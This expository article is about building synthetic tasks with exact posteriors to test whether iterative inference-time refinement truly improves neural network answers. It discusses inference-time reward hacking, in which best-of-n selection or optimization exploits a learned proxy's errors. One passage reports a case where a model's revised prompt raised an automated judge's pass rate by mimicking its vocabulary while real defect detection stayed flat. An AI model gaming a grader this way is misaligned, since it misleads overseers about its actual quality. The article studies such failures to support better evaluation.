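# Synthetic tasks with known answers for checking gains from iterative inference

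## Why is a rising score not proof of a better answer?

Iterative refinement means improving a neural network's first answer at the time of use, through repeated updates, sampling or search, without changing the network's weights. Examples include a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and a program that draws a hundred candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Most current systems guide these steps with something learned from data, such as a reward model trained on human ratings. A learned score can rise because the answer got better or because the steps found an answer whose score is too high. To tell the two apart, researchers build synthetic tasks, which are artificial problems where they can compute the correct answer, true score or true probability distribution and check every refined answer against it.

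### A posterior and its approximations

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, rain leaves the lawn wet 90% of the time, and a sprinkler or dew wets it on 10% of nights without rain. Out of 100 nights, the lawn is wet on 18 nights with rain and 8 without. Someone who wakes up to wet grass should therefore put the probability of rain at 18/26, or about 0.69. This is the posterior, the probability of an unknown given the data. The 20% is the prior, and the 90% and 10% are the likelihood, the probability of the observation under each explanation.

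*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same lawn example to show why exact inference becomes impractical. Snow, sleet and sprinklers could also have wet the grass, alone or in combination, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all the possibilities. That sum has about a million terms with 20 yes-or-no unknowns and about 10^30 with 100, so people approximate it in most problems of interest.

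*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares two broad ways to compute an approximate posterior. Iterative methods optimize it afresh for each data point. Amortized inference trains one function, usually a neural network, that maps any data point to its approximate posterior. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw parameter values from the prior, simulate a dataset from each, and train the network to give high probability to the parameters that produced the data. A new dataset then needs only one forward pass. The method is called amortized because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many later uses. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the example of the language model BLOOM, which took over a million hours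 of computing to train and afterwards produced text on a single graphics processor.

A network trained to do well on average over the prior may be imprecise on the particular observation of interest, as *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) points out. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses the term "amortization gap" for the accuracy lost by using one network for every example instead of optimizing separately for each. A further loss arises when the chosen family of distributions cannot match the true posterior. Refinement is meant to close the amortization gap by starting from the network's output and continuing to work on a single query.

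### Exact objectives and learned ones

Whether the extra work helps depends on what the steps are climbing. Take first the case where prior and likelihood are known formulas. Many methods then adjust an approximate posterior $q$ so as to raise a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, give the identity that justifies this, which can be written

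$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the data, $z$ the unknown, and the KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the posterior (it is zero when they are equal). The left side does not depend on $q$. Whatever the steps add to the bound they take off the divergence, so a higher objective is a gain by definition, at least in this measure of distance.

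Sampling methods can use an exact objective too. Li and colleagues weight each of the network's draws by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the probability the network assigned to the draw, so that draws the network produces too often count for less. In one test they simulated 1,000 datasets from a wider prior than the one used to train the network. The network's own draws passed their checks for 523 datasets. Reweighted draws passed for 357 of the other 477, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough, gave acceptable draws for 87 of the remaining 120. Across their four problems, the reweighted draws came almost as close to reference posteriors as the MCMC draws did. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) also reports that optional reweighting can improve the output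 of a single network that handles many different models.

When the likelihood is learned, the identity still holds, but its posterior is now the learned model's. In the lawn example, suppose the training data contained few sprinkler mornings, so the model puts the chance of wet grass on a dry night at 2% when the true chance is 10%. Its posterior for rain is then 0.18/0.196, or about 0.92, while the correct posterior is 0.69. If the network's first guess is 0.60, refinement moves it up to 0.92, raising the bound at each step. The early steps bring the guess closer to 0.69, but the later ones carry it past, and it ends further from the correct answer than it began. The recorded objective values don't show when the guess passed 0.69.

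Selecting among candidates can cause the same problem in a different way. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one that the proxy, the learned stand-in for true quality, scores highest. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. This can happen without any part of the system representing the proxy's weakness; as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, keeping the high scorers is enough. Bengio and colleagues use the term "false treasures" for what an optimizer finds in an overconfident world model but which doesn't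 exist outside it.

Errors in a proxy are dangerous when they rank a worse answer above a better one among the answers the refinement can reach. By contrast, Wahi gives the case of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all the answers correctly, so best-of-n under that proxy does no systematic harm.

### Gain, no change, exploitation

Extra steps on a learned objective can therefore have three results. True quality may rise, which is a real gain. It may stay the same. Or the proxy score may rise because of errors in the proxy while true quality stalls or falls, which is exploitation.

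Learned objectives do produce real gains. Benfeghoul and colleagues tested a refinement method on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its behaviour inside that model. At each decision, the method imagines several futures from the agent's current estimate of its situation and uses the learned model to measure how uncertain or inconsistent they are. It then adjusts the estimate by gradient steps to reduce that uncertainty or inconsistency, without retraining anything. On visual 3D navigation tasks, the agent reconstructed its surroundings more accurately and performed better. Looking at more future states improved performance further in these tasks, where the agent sees only part of its world, but not in a fully visible Atari game. This fits the idea that refinement helps when the first pass leaves something to infer.

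A confidence proxy can rise while accuracy stays flat. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) reports results on 12 tasks for an optimization guided by a proxy for a language model's confidence. Larger proxy gains went with larger accuracy gains overall (p = 0.03), so the proxy was informative. But on one task, Duplication Check, where the only labels are True and False, the proxy rose a great deal and accuracy hardly changed. The model became more confident in its answers but no better at telling the cases apart. Judged as a posterior, its output may well have become worse, because rising confidence without rising accuracy leads to overconfidence unless the model was underconfident to begin with.

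For exploitation, Wahi describes a production system in which an automated judge graded the rationales that a model wrote. A revision of the model's prompt took the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did so by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model's precision at identifying defects, the actual job, did not change. True quality stalled here and did not fall, but the rise went through a flaw in the judge, and that makes it exploitation. (The change was to a stored prompt that later inputs would reuse, so the flaw would have affected a whole class of answers and not just one.)

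One run can also pass from gain to exploitation, as the lawn example did at 0.69. The proxy climbs throughout.

### What ordinary benchmarks miss

A standard benchmark can miss differences between refined answers. If it counts correct predictions, the answers 0.60, 0.69 and 0.92 all get the same score, because each counts as a prediction of rain, which is correct on 69% of wet mornings.

Scoring the probabilities themselves is better, for instance by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Over many wet mornings, 0.69 gets the best average score. But each morning supplies only one label, rain or no rain, and on the 69% of wet mornings when it did rain, 0.92 scores higher. It takes about 50 wet mornings for the average difference in score between 0.69 and 0.92 to reach two standard errors. It takes over 4,000 to separate 0.69 from 0.72, a shift closer to what one refinement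 step might cause. Benchmark questions seldom repeat, so an evaluator has to pool different ones, and gains on some can hide exploitation on others.

For text, there is usually no true posterior to check an answer against. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) leaves natural language aside for this reason, and adds that large language models are too entangled with their training data for anyone to separate genuine probabilistic computation from memorization.

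When labels are missing, evaluators often use a second model as judge. If that judge shares the proxy's faults, such as a bias toward long answers, both scores rise together and the agreement looks like confirmation. Wahi calls true reward an idealization for this reason. In practice, researchers use independently written tests, expert review or some other imperfect instrument instead, and Wahi asks them to state what their independent check measures.

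On a synthetic task these obstacles go away, because the experimenter wrote the process that generates the data. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) calls the ability to test on a great many synthetic observations the most important advantage of amortized algorithms, which need little compute for each new answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that small transformers, answering in a single pass, matched the uncertainty of the exact posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit. They could not have detected agreement that close, or a similarly small discrepancy, without the exact answer.

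### Why it matters for AI built on honest probabilities

Some proposals for safer AI depend on the quality of such estimates. Bengio and colleagues (2025) want to build a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are and pursues no goals. It could serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. If refinement lowers that estimate from 5% to 0.1% because of a learned error, the harmful action goes through. In the proposed design, a trained inference network gives quick answers, and additional run-time computation is supposed to refine them. Bengio and colleagues compare this extra computation to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo and to chains of thought in language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps both modes. Its Predictor can answer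 directly ("system 1"), or it can average over sets of relevant statements that a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes ("system 2").

The two papers make limited claims about the benefits of computing power. The 2025 paper says that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers", but its argument is about training. The correct probability is the only optimum of the training objective, and a larger network trained on more synthetic examples approaches it, with a guarantee only in the limit. The paper also says that run-time deliberation will improve predictions, but offers no comparable guarantee. One objective it suggests for this stage looks for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer, yet Duplication Check reduced uncertainty without accuracy to match. The 2026 paper makes weaker claims. It says that the Explainer "can improve" predictions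 at run time, states convergence to the posterior during training as an assumption, notes that the error rate "need not decrease monotonically" when data or computation are finite, and leaves corrections for finite computation out of scope. The Predictor itself assigns probabilities to the statements that the Explainer proposes, so averaging over more statements can reduce the effect of scattered mistakes but has no obvious way to remove a mistake that the Predictor makes every time.

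## How are tasks with a known posterior built?

The posterior in the lawn example is easy to compute, but the example has a single unknown with two values, so a network could learn the answer as one number. A useful test problem has to be hard enough that the network's first answer can be improved, yet simple enough that a trusted calculation can still find the posterior. Researchers have found several ways to build such problems.

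### Closed form

For some pairs of prior and likelihood the posterior is a formula. Suppose an unknown $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument reports $y$, which is $\theta$ plus normal noise of variance 0.25. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2\times 0.25}\;=\;-\tfrac{5}{2}\theta^2+4y\theta+\text{const}\;=\;-\tfrac{5}{2}\left(\theta-\tfrac{4}{5}y\right)^2+\text{const}.$$

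The right-hand side is the log of a normal density with mean $0.8y$ and variance $1/5$. If the instrument reads 1.0, the posterior has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2.

The error of any proposed answer can now be measured by its KL divergence from the known posterior. When two normal distributions have the same variance, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. A network that answers with mean 0.70 and the right variance is off by 0.025 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A refinement step that moves the mean to 0.78 cuts the error to 0.001 nats, while one that overshoots to 0.95 raises it to 0.056 nats.

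The same algebra works with many unknowns. Agarwal and colleagues used a linear regression with three weights, where the network receives six noisy examples and predicts the output for a new input. If $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ the outputs, the posterior over the weights has covariance $\Sigma=(I+X^\top X/0.25)^{-1}$ and mean $\Sigma X^\top y/0.25$. Most of the computation is inverting a matrix with one row per weight, which is feasible for thousands of weights, and the only error comes from rounding. But if even a small neural network replaces the linear function, the integral in Bayes' rule no longer has a formula.

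### Enumeration

When the unknown has a finite number of possible values, a computer can find the exact posterior by scoring every value and dividing each score by the total. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) does this for Bayesian networks. The structure of a Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The paper's method, DAG-GFlowNet, trains a neural network to build a DAG one arrow at a time and to decide when to stop. If training succeeds, the network generates each DAG with its posterior probability, which is proportional to the DAG's prior times the likelihood of the data under it.

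To check this, they generated a random network over five variables and drew 100 data points from it. They then scored all 29,281 DAGs on five nodes and normalized the scores to sum to one, which gave the exact posterior. They repeated this with 20 different networks. For each pair of variables, they compared the exact and learned probabilities of a direct arrow, of a path through other variables, and of one variable lying in the other's Markov blanket (the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it). The exact and learned values correlated strongly on all three, but correlation can miss systematic errors. If every learned probability had been halfway between the exact value and 0.5, the correlation would still have been perfect, whereas a divergence between the exact and learned distributions over all 29,281 DAGs would have revealed the error.

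Deleu and colleagues put the practical limit at five nodes. There are 25 DAGs on three nodes and 543 on four, but 3.8 million on six and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. Some exact quantities can still be computed for larger graphs. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) describes dynamic programming methods, which store partial sums and reuse them. When the score splits into one term per variable, these methods give the exact probability of each arrow in time proportional to $d\,3^d$ for $d$ variables. For 11 variables that is about two million operations, compared with more than 10^22 graphs. Whole graphs can also be drawn from the exact posterior, with computation that grows roughly as $2.829^d$. This growth is still exponential, so the methods can handle a few dozen variables at the very most.

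Even these partial truths can change how we interpret a result. Deleu and colleagues applied DAG-GFlowNet to 5,400 measurements of proteins in human immune cells, some taken after chemical interventions. They scored it by how well its arrow probabilities ranked the arrows of a published reference diagram, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DAG-GFlowNet reached 0.700, and an MCMC sampler reached 0.665. The exact arrow probabilities, which Eaton and Murphy had computed in 2007, reached only 0.816, so approximation error does not explain well over half of the gap between DAG-GFlowNet's score and a perfect one. Deleu and colleagues treat 0.816 as an upper bound. That is a little too strong, because a wrong posterior could beat the right one by luck on a single reference diagram, and this diagram may itself be incomplete.

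### Recursion and symmetry

Some problems have too many hypotheses to list but enough structure that the posterior can be computed without listing them. Agarwal and colleagues built two tasks of this sort, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels".

In the bijection task, a hidden rule pairs each of V input symbols with a different output symbol. The network reads pairs one after another and must predict the partner of the next input, which it has not met before. All V! rules are equally likely at the start, and each revealed pair eliminates the rules that contradict it. Take V = 4, with one pair revealed. Six rules are left, and each of the three unused outputs is the right answer in two of them, so the posterior gives each a probability of 1/3. The same symmetry holds at every position. Before the k-th answer, the posterior is uniform over the V − k + 1 unused outputs, and its entropy, a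 measure of the remaining uncertainty, is

$$H(k)=\log_2(V-k+1)\ \text{bits}.$$

For V = 4, this gives 2, 1.585, 1 and then 0 bits. The drops get larger as fewer outputs remain, and only the last is a full bit. The formula is easy to compute however large V is. The experiments used V = 20.

The hidden Markov task needs a calculation at every step. A hidden state jumps at random between five values according to a table of transition probabilities, and each state emits one of five symbols according to a second table. The network receives both tables at the start of the sequence, then the symbols. The exact belief about the current state comes from the forward algorithm:

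$$b_t(j)=\frac{e_j(o_t)}{c_t}\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,P_{ij}.$$

Here the belief $b_t(j)$ is the probability of state $j$ after $t$ symbols, $P_{ij}$ is the chance of a jump from state $i$ to state $j$, $e_j(o_t)$ is the chance that state $j$ emits the symbol $o_t$, and $c_t$ is the constant that makes the beliefs sum to one. The sum updates the old beliefs for one random jump, and the factor in front reweights the result by each state's chance of emitting $o_t$.

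In an example with two states, A and B, the state stays the same at each step with probability 0.9. State A emits "1" with probability 0.8, and state B does so with probability 0.3. If the belief in A is 0.73, it drops to 0.68 after one transition, because some probability moves to B. If the next symbol is "0", which A emits with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.7, the belief in A falls to 0.38.

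For five states and a sequence of 20 symbols, the algorithm takes about 500 multiplications, although there are nearly 10^14 possible state histories. The number of multiplications per step grows with the square of the number of states, which becomes a problem when each state combines many variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about a million states, and each step takes about 10^12 multiplications. The only error is rounding as long as the algorithm is practical to run.

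Every sequence uses a new random rule or a new pair of tables, depending on the task. If the same few instances recurred, a network could memorize their answers, and the test would measure its memory. The bijection task has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible rules. Even with 64 new rules at each of the 150,000 training steps, training would cover fewer than ten million, so the chance that a given test rule had already occurred would be about four in a trillion. Very short contexts do recur, since there are only 400 ways to reveal a single pair. But there are more than 10^12 ways to reveal five pairs in order, so from the fifth pair on the network has to compute its answer.

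Fresh instances rule out recall but not a shortcut that works on typical sequences, so Agarwal and colleagues added other checks. They renamed the hidden states at random, which should change nothing, and the network's errors stayed the same. They also took networks trained on sequences of 20 symbols and tested them on sequences of 30 and 50. Errors grew smoothly, with no jump past 20 symbols, where a network that had learned a separate trick for each position should have failed abruptly.

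### A frozen model declared to be the world

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtained exact posteriors for realistic images, rather than for simple tasks such as bijections and five-state chains. It fitted a generative model to real photographs, froze it, and treated the model's distribution as the true data distribution for the test.

The model is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into random noise through reversible steps. Run backwards, it turns noise into images. Because each step is reversible and the amount by which it stretches or squeezes space is computable, the flow also gives the exact probability density of any image:

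$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|,$$

where $f$ maps the image $x$ to noise, $p_Z$ is the density of the noise, and the last term accounts for the stretching. Khorasani and colleagues trained separate flows on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, about 15,000 in all. To find the true posterior for a generated picture, they evaluate its density under all three flows and apply Bayes' rule. If the log density under "cat" is 2.3 higher than under "dog" and 10 higher than under "wild", and the classes are equally common, the picture is a cat with probability 0.91 and a dog with probability 0.09.

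That probability applies within a world that Khorasani and colleagues define by the frozen flows, the image preprocessing and the chosen class frequencies. Within that world, the posterior is exact up to floating-point error. They can therefore compute the best possible classifier's error rate, which is 0.23% on the animal pictures and 4.03% on a 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They can also split a classifier's average log loss into the entropy of the true posterior, which no method can remove, and the KL divergence from the true posterior to the classifier's answer. On ordinary photographs, only the sum of the two can be measured.

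The denominator of Bayes' rule has one term per class, so with a thousand classes, each image requires a thousand density evaluations. This approach suits unknowns with a short list of possible values, such as a label. For a continuous unknown, the sum would become an integral.

Another weakness is that the animal pictures generated by the flows differ from photographs. They are smoother, with 56–69% of the fine-texture variance found in photographs. About 36% of them lie near some training picture in a space of image features, although inspection showed different individual animals in similar poses. The posterior is still exact, but these weaknesses limit how far a result on such pictures applies to photographs.

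### Long sampling runs

Most statistical models in practical use allow none of these shortcuts. The alternative is to run MCMC for a long time, check the result, and store the draws to use in place of the exact posterior. *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database that pairs statistical models with datasets and, where possible, adds a reference posterior of at least 10,000 draws. Benchmarks for simulators also rely on stored reference draws.

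A long run qualifies only if its successive draws are nearly independent, with an average correlation below 0.05 between neighbours. The statistic $\hat R$, which compares the spread between separate runs with the spread inside each one, must be below 1.01. The sampler must also report no "divergent transitions", which are a sign that it has hit a region too sharply curved for its step size.

A model that fails these checks can sometimes be rewritten in an equivalent form that passes. The "eight schools" model, a textbook example about the effects of exam coaching, has a funnel-shaped posterior with a neck so narrow that samplers get stuck. *posteriordb* takes the reference draws from an equivalent version of the model that has no funnel.

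Estimates from reference draws have sampling error, which limits what a test can detect. The average of 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of one hundredth of the parameter's posterior standard deviation, or about 0.0045 in the instrument example, where that standard deviation is 0.45. This is small enough to clearly detect a refinement step that moves the estimated mean from 0.70 to 0.78, but detecting a move from 0.798 to 0.800 would take a million draws or more. The relative error is larger for rare events. An outcome with posterior probability 0.1% appears in about ten of the 10,000 draws, give or take three, so the reference estimate of its probability is uncertain by roughly a third.

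The draws can also be wrong in ways that no check reveals. If a posterior has two separate peaks and every run finds the same one, the runs agree and $\hat R$ looks perfect. Magnusson and colleagues therefore rank long MCMC runs last among sources of truth, behind formulas and independent draws. Only 46 of the 147 posteriors in the database have reference draws. The rest include models with a combinatorial number of peaks, such as Bayesian neural networks. A quick first answer is likely to be poor on such problems, so this way of building tasks tends to fail where refinement could help most.

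### How close one forward pass already comes

On several of these tasks a trained network's single-pass answer is already very good, which sets a high baseline for refinement.

| Task | Network | Error of a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with three weights (Agarwal and colleagues) | Transformer | 0.034 nats (KL) |
| Bijection, 20 symbols (Agarwal and colleagues) | Transformer | 0.003 bits (entropy) |
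| Hidden Markov, 20 symbols, as in training (Agarwal and colleagues) | Transformer | 0.000075 bits (entropy) |
| Hidden Markov, 50 symbols (Agarwal and colleagues) | Transformer | 0.029 bits (entropy) |
| Animal pictures, 40,000 training images (Khorasani and colleagues) | ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 0.026 nats (KL) |
| Animal pictures, 40,000 training images (Khorasani and colleagues) | Vision transformer | 0.117 nats (KL) |

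The entropy figures measure only whether the network is as uncertain as it should be. A network that is certain of a wrong answer has the same entropy as one that is certain of the right answer, so a full comparison has to use the whole distribution. Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison on the hidden Markov task and report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (roughly, the share of probability in the wrong place) of 0.018. Those two numbers are incompatible, because a divergence that small allows a total variation distance of at most 0.015, even on the looser of its two usual definitions. The real divergence may be several times larger than reported, though it would still be tiny.

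The baseline also depends heavily on how the network was set up. In a comparison of architectures, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times the figure in the table. A refinement method tested on that second network could show a large gain that better training would also have given. An experimenter who wants a large gap can create one by lengthening the sequences or damaging the network. When Agarwal and colleagues disabled attention in the top two layers, the error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but reached 1.79 at 50 symbols, out of a possible 2.32.

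There is more to gain on the animal pictures. The ResNet's divergence of 0.026 nats is about twice the 0.012 nats of uncertainty that no classifier could remove, and the vision transformer's is nearly ten times as large.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of this baseline in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new table with known labels and one unlabelled row, it returns a probability for each possible label in one pass. They separate three sources of error in such a network. Context error comes from having few labelled rows, and exact Bayesian inference would have it too. Prior error arises when real tables differ from the synthetic ones. Amortization error is the divergence between the network's answer and the exact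 Bayesian prediction under the prior that generated the synthetic tables. Refinement toward that prediction can remove only the amortization error.

To measure this, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a reference posterior, but the synthetic tables used to train current networks of this kind don't provide one. Each table comes from a random causal graph with some variables hidden and others cut into categories, so nobody can evaluate the likelihood that MCMC requires. They kept a realistic generator for the input columns but used a small random neural network with known structure to produce the labels. For each test task, they then ran 24 MCMC chains of 60,000 steps. The label model is a Bayesian neural network, a kind of model for which *posteriordb* has no reference draws. MCMC can still provide a reference here because the test needs only the predictions. Many different settings of the weights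 predict the same labels, and the pooled predictions stopped improving after about 12 chains.

The network stayed close to the reference at every table size, from 4 to 4,096 labelled rows, though the reference remained slightly better. With 1,024 or more labelled rows, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the total divergence, and these inputs lay near the boundary between the two labels. A refinement test that averages over typical queries will therefore consist mostly of cases with almost nothing left to gain.

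With 4,096 labelled rows, the network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the inputs. An ordinary calibration check would have missed this, because the network was not notably overconfident or underconfident when averaged over inputs. The gap between the network and the chains also grew when Hülskamp and colleagues stretched the input values beyond the range common in training.

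The reference was also unreliable in two cases. The chains disagreed most with one another near the label boundary, so for a single input there we can't tell how much of the gap between the network and the reference is the network's error. In a regression version with little noise and very large tables, the pooled chains became too spread out, and the network predicted better than the reference. If a refinement method were scored by its distance from those draws, its score would get worse as its predictions improved.

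Some error remains even with larger networks and more training data. Hülskamp and colleagues had no reference for the full synthetic prior, so they trained several networks independently and measured how often the networks gave different labels. Beyond about 10,000 training tables, more data lowered that rate only from 9.1% to 7.6% on a benchmark of real tables, and the pattern was the same on synthetic tables. Increasing network size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered it from 7.5% to 5.9%. They suggest that the inputs the networks disagree on are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training objective. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

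Averaging the predictions of independently trained networks reduces this error and is a simple way to use more computation on each query. The average's expected log loss is never higher than its typical member's, and it is lower wherever the members disagree. An average of eight networks of 27.5 million parameters beat the typical member on all 51 real datasets in the benchmark. But averaging removes only the part of the error on which the networks differ. Mistakes they all share don't show up as disagreement, so finding them requires a reference posterior.

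## How is each refinement step measured against the truth?

With a reference posterior, an experimenter can score the answer after every refinement step and plot its true quality beside the proxy score. The same steps can improve the answer under one measure of true quality and worsen it under another.

### The direction of the KL divergence

$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ averages $\log(q/p)$ over draws from the answer $q$, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ averages $\log(p/q)$ over draws from the true posterior $p$. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) explain in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* that $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ penalizes an answer for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ penalizes it for leaving out regions where the posterior has a lot.

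Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks, each a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5. A broad answer is a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 26, which covers both peaks and the empty space between them. A narrow answer matches the peak at −5 and ignores the other.

| Measure | Broad answer | Narrow answer |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p), in nats | 3.7 | 0.69 |
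| KL(p‖q), in nats | 0.94 | 24.3 |
| Total variation distance | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Refining the broad answer into the narrow one would cut $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ by four fifths but multiply $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ by about 26. The broad answer also has exactly the posterior's mean and variance, so an evaluator who compared only those would find no error.

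Raising the ELBO lowers $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, but this can happen because $q$ stops covering one of the peaks of $p$, which limits what an exact objective guarantees. Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond ELBOs* that other scores computed from samples of $q$ share this weakness. To detect a missing peak, they use an evidence upper bound, which equals $\log p(x)+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. Computing it requires exact samples from the true posterior, which were available for only five of their 12 test distributions.

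### Total variation and marginal probabilities

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to interpret, but it gives little weight to rare events. If the posterior puts the chance of a harmful outcome at 1% and the answer puts it at 0.01%, the distance can be less than 0.01, even though the answer understates the risk a hundredfold. The distance also changes little while the answer is far from the truth. A normal answer centered ten standard deviations away scores 1.00, and it still scores 0.99 after refinement halves the gap.

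When the unknown has many parts, researchers often compare the probability of each part separately, as Deleu and colleagues did for the arrows of a graph. These marginal probabilities can all be right while the joint distribution is wrong. For example, suppose two components either both work or both fail, with probability 50% each. An answer that treats them as independent gives each the correct 50% chance of failure, but it puts the chance that both fail at 25% instead of 50%, and the chance that only one fails at 50% instead of zero.

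Samplers that build an answer through a series of choices, such as DAG-GFlowNet, pose a different problem because many paths can lead to the same graph, and adding up their probabilities is usually impractical. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that the divergence between two distributions over whole paths is never smaller than the divergence between the resulting distributions over final answers. A low path divergence therefore guarantees accurate answers, but a drop in path divergence doesn't guarantee improvement, since the sampler may only have changed the order in which it adds arrows.

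### Measures that need only samples

Computing either divergence or the total variation distance exactly requires the densities of both the truth and the answer, but the experimenter often has only draws. Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) therefore settled on the classifier two-sample test in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*. They trained a small neural network to tell 10,000 reference draws from 10,000 draws of the approximation, and recorded its accuracy on held-out draws. An accuracy of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the classifier always tells the two sets of draws apart.

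They chose this test after comparing measures on Two Moons, a task whose posterior consists of two crescents. Maximum mean discrepancy, a popular kernel-based measure, had trouble distinguishing markedly different posteriors at its usual settings. Another common score is the distance between the observed data and new data simulated from the estimated posterior. A good single guess can score well even if the distribution around it is wrong.

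A perfect classifier has an accuracy of one half plus half the total variation distance, so the test has the same weaknesses as that measure. With 20,000 held-out draws, the accuracy has a standard error of about 0.0035, so a total variation distance below roughly 0.014 can't be reliably distinguished from zero. Real classifiers are imperfect, and a score near 0.5 may mean only that the classifier failed to learn.

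Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025), in *CoLT*, used a true posterior that lies on a thin tree-shaped figure and made a slightly wrong version by adding noise with standard deviation 0.015. The classifier test detected the difference in none of their trials, while their own test detected it in 87.7%. For each dataset, their test learns a location where the truth and the approximation differ most, then checks whether the true value is nearer to or further from that location than the approximation's draws are. Even with noise of 0.04, the classifier test detected the difference only 6.5% of the time. The classifier test's task was harder here than in Lueckmann and colleagues' benchmark, because it had one true draw per dataset and had to learn a rule for all datasets at once. It should do better on a task with thousands of reference draws for each query.

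Many simulators provide only one true value per dataset, so the natural score is the log of the density that the answer assigns to that value. Averaged over many simulated datasets, this score ranks methods by their average $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. On a few datasets it can favour the wrong answer, just as 0.92 outscored the correct 0.69 on each rainy morning in the lawn example. With ten datasets per task, Lueckmann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 between this score and the classifier test on Two Moons.

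Calibration checks use the same kind of data to test whether true values fall inside an answer's 90% ranges 90% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every night passes if it rains on 20% of nights. Similarly, Lueckmann and colleagues note that an approximate posterior that just repeats the prior passes simulation-based calibration. Refinement could therefore erase everything the network had inferred from the data without harming calibration.

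For a puzzle with a single solution, researchers usually report exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are completely right. This measure ignores partial progress, so if refinement raises the number of correct cells in a sudoku from 30 to 80 out of 81, the score stays at zero. The share of correct cells would show the change, but it can rise for a long time without the method solving a single puzzle, so it makes sense to report both. Where several solutions are valid, a checker has to test whether the answer follows the puzzle's rules instead of comparing it with one stored solution.

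### Bracketing the marginal likelihood

Many models have a computable prior and likelihood but no formula for the posterior. For these models, the log marginal likelihood $\log p(x)$ is enough to score any answer whose density is computable, because subtracting the ELBO from it gives the true divergence, by the ELBO identity given earlier. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, showed how to bracket $\log p(x)$ between two estimates.

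The lower estimate comes from annealed importance sampling. The algorithm starts with a draw from the prior, then gradually changes the prior into the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1. At each stage it multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the new density to the old one at the current draw, then moves the draw with an MCMC step. The final weight equals $p(x)$ on average. Its logarithm is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The chance that the logarithm is too high by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$, which is under 1% for 5 nats.

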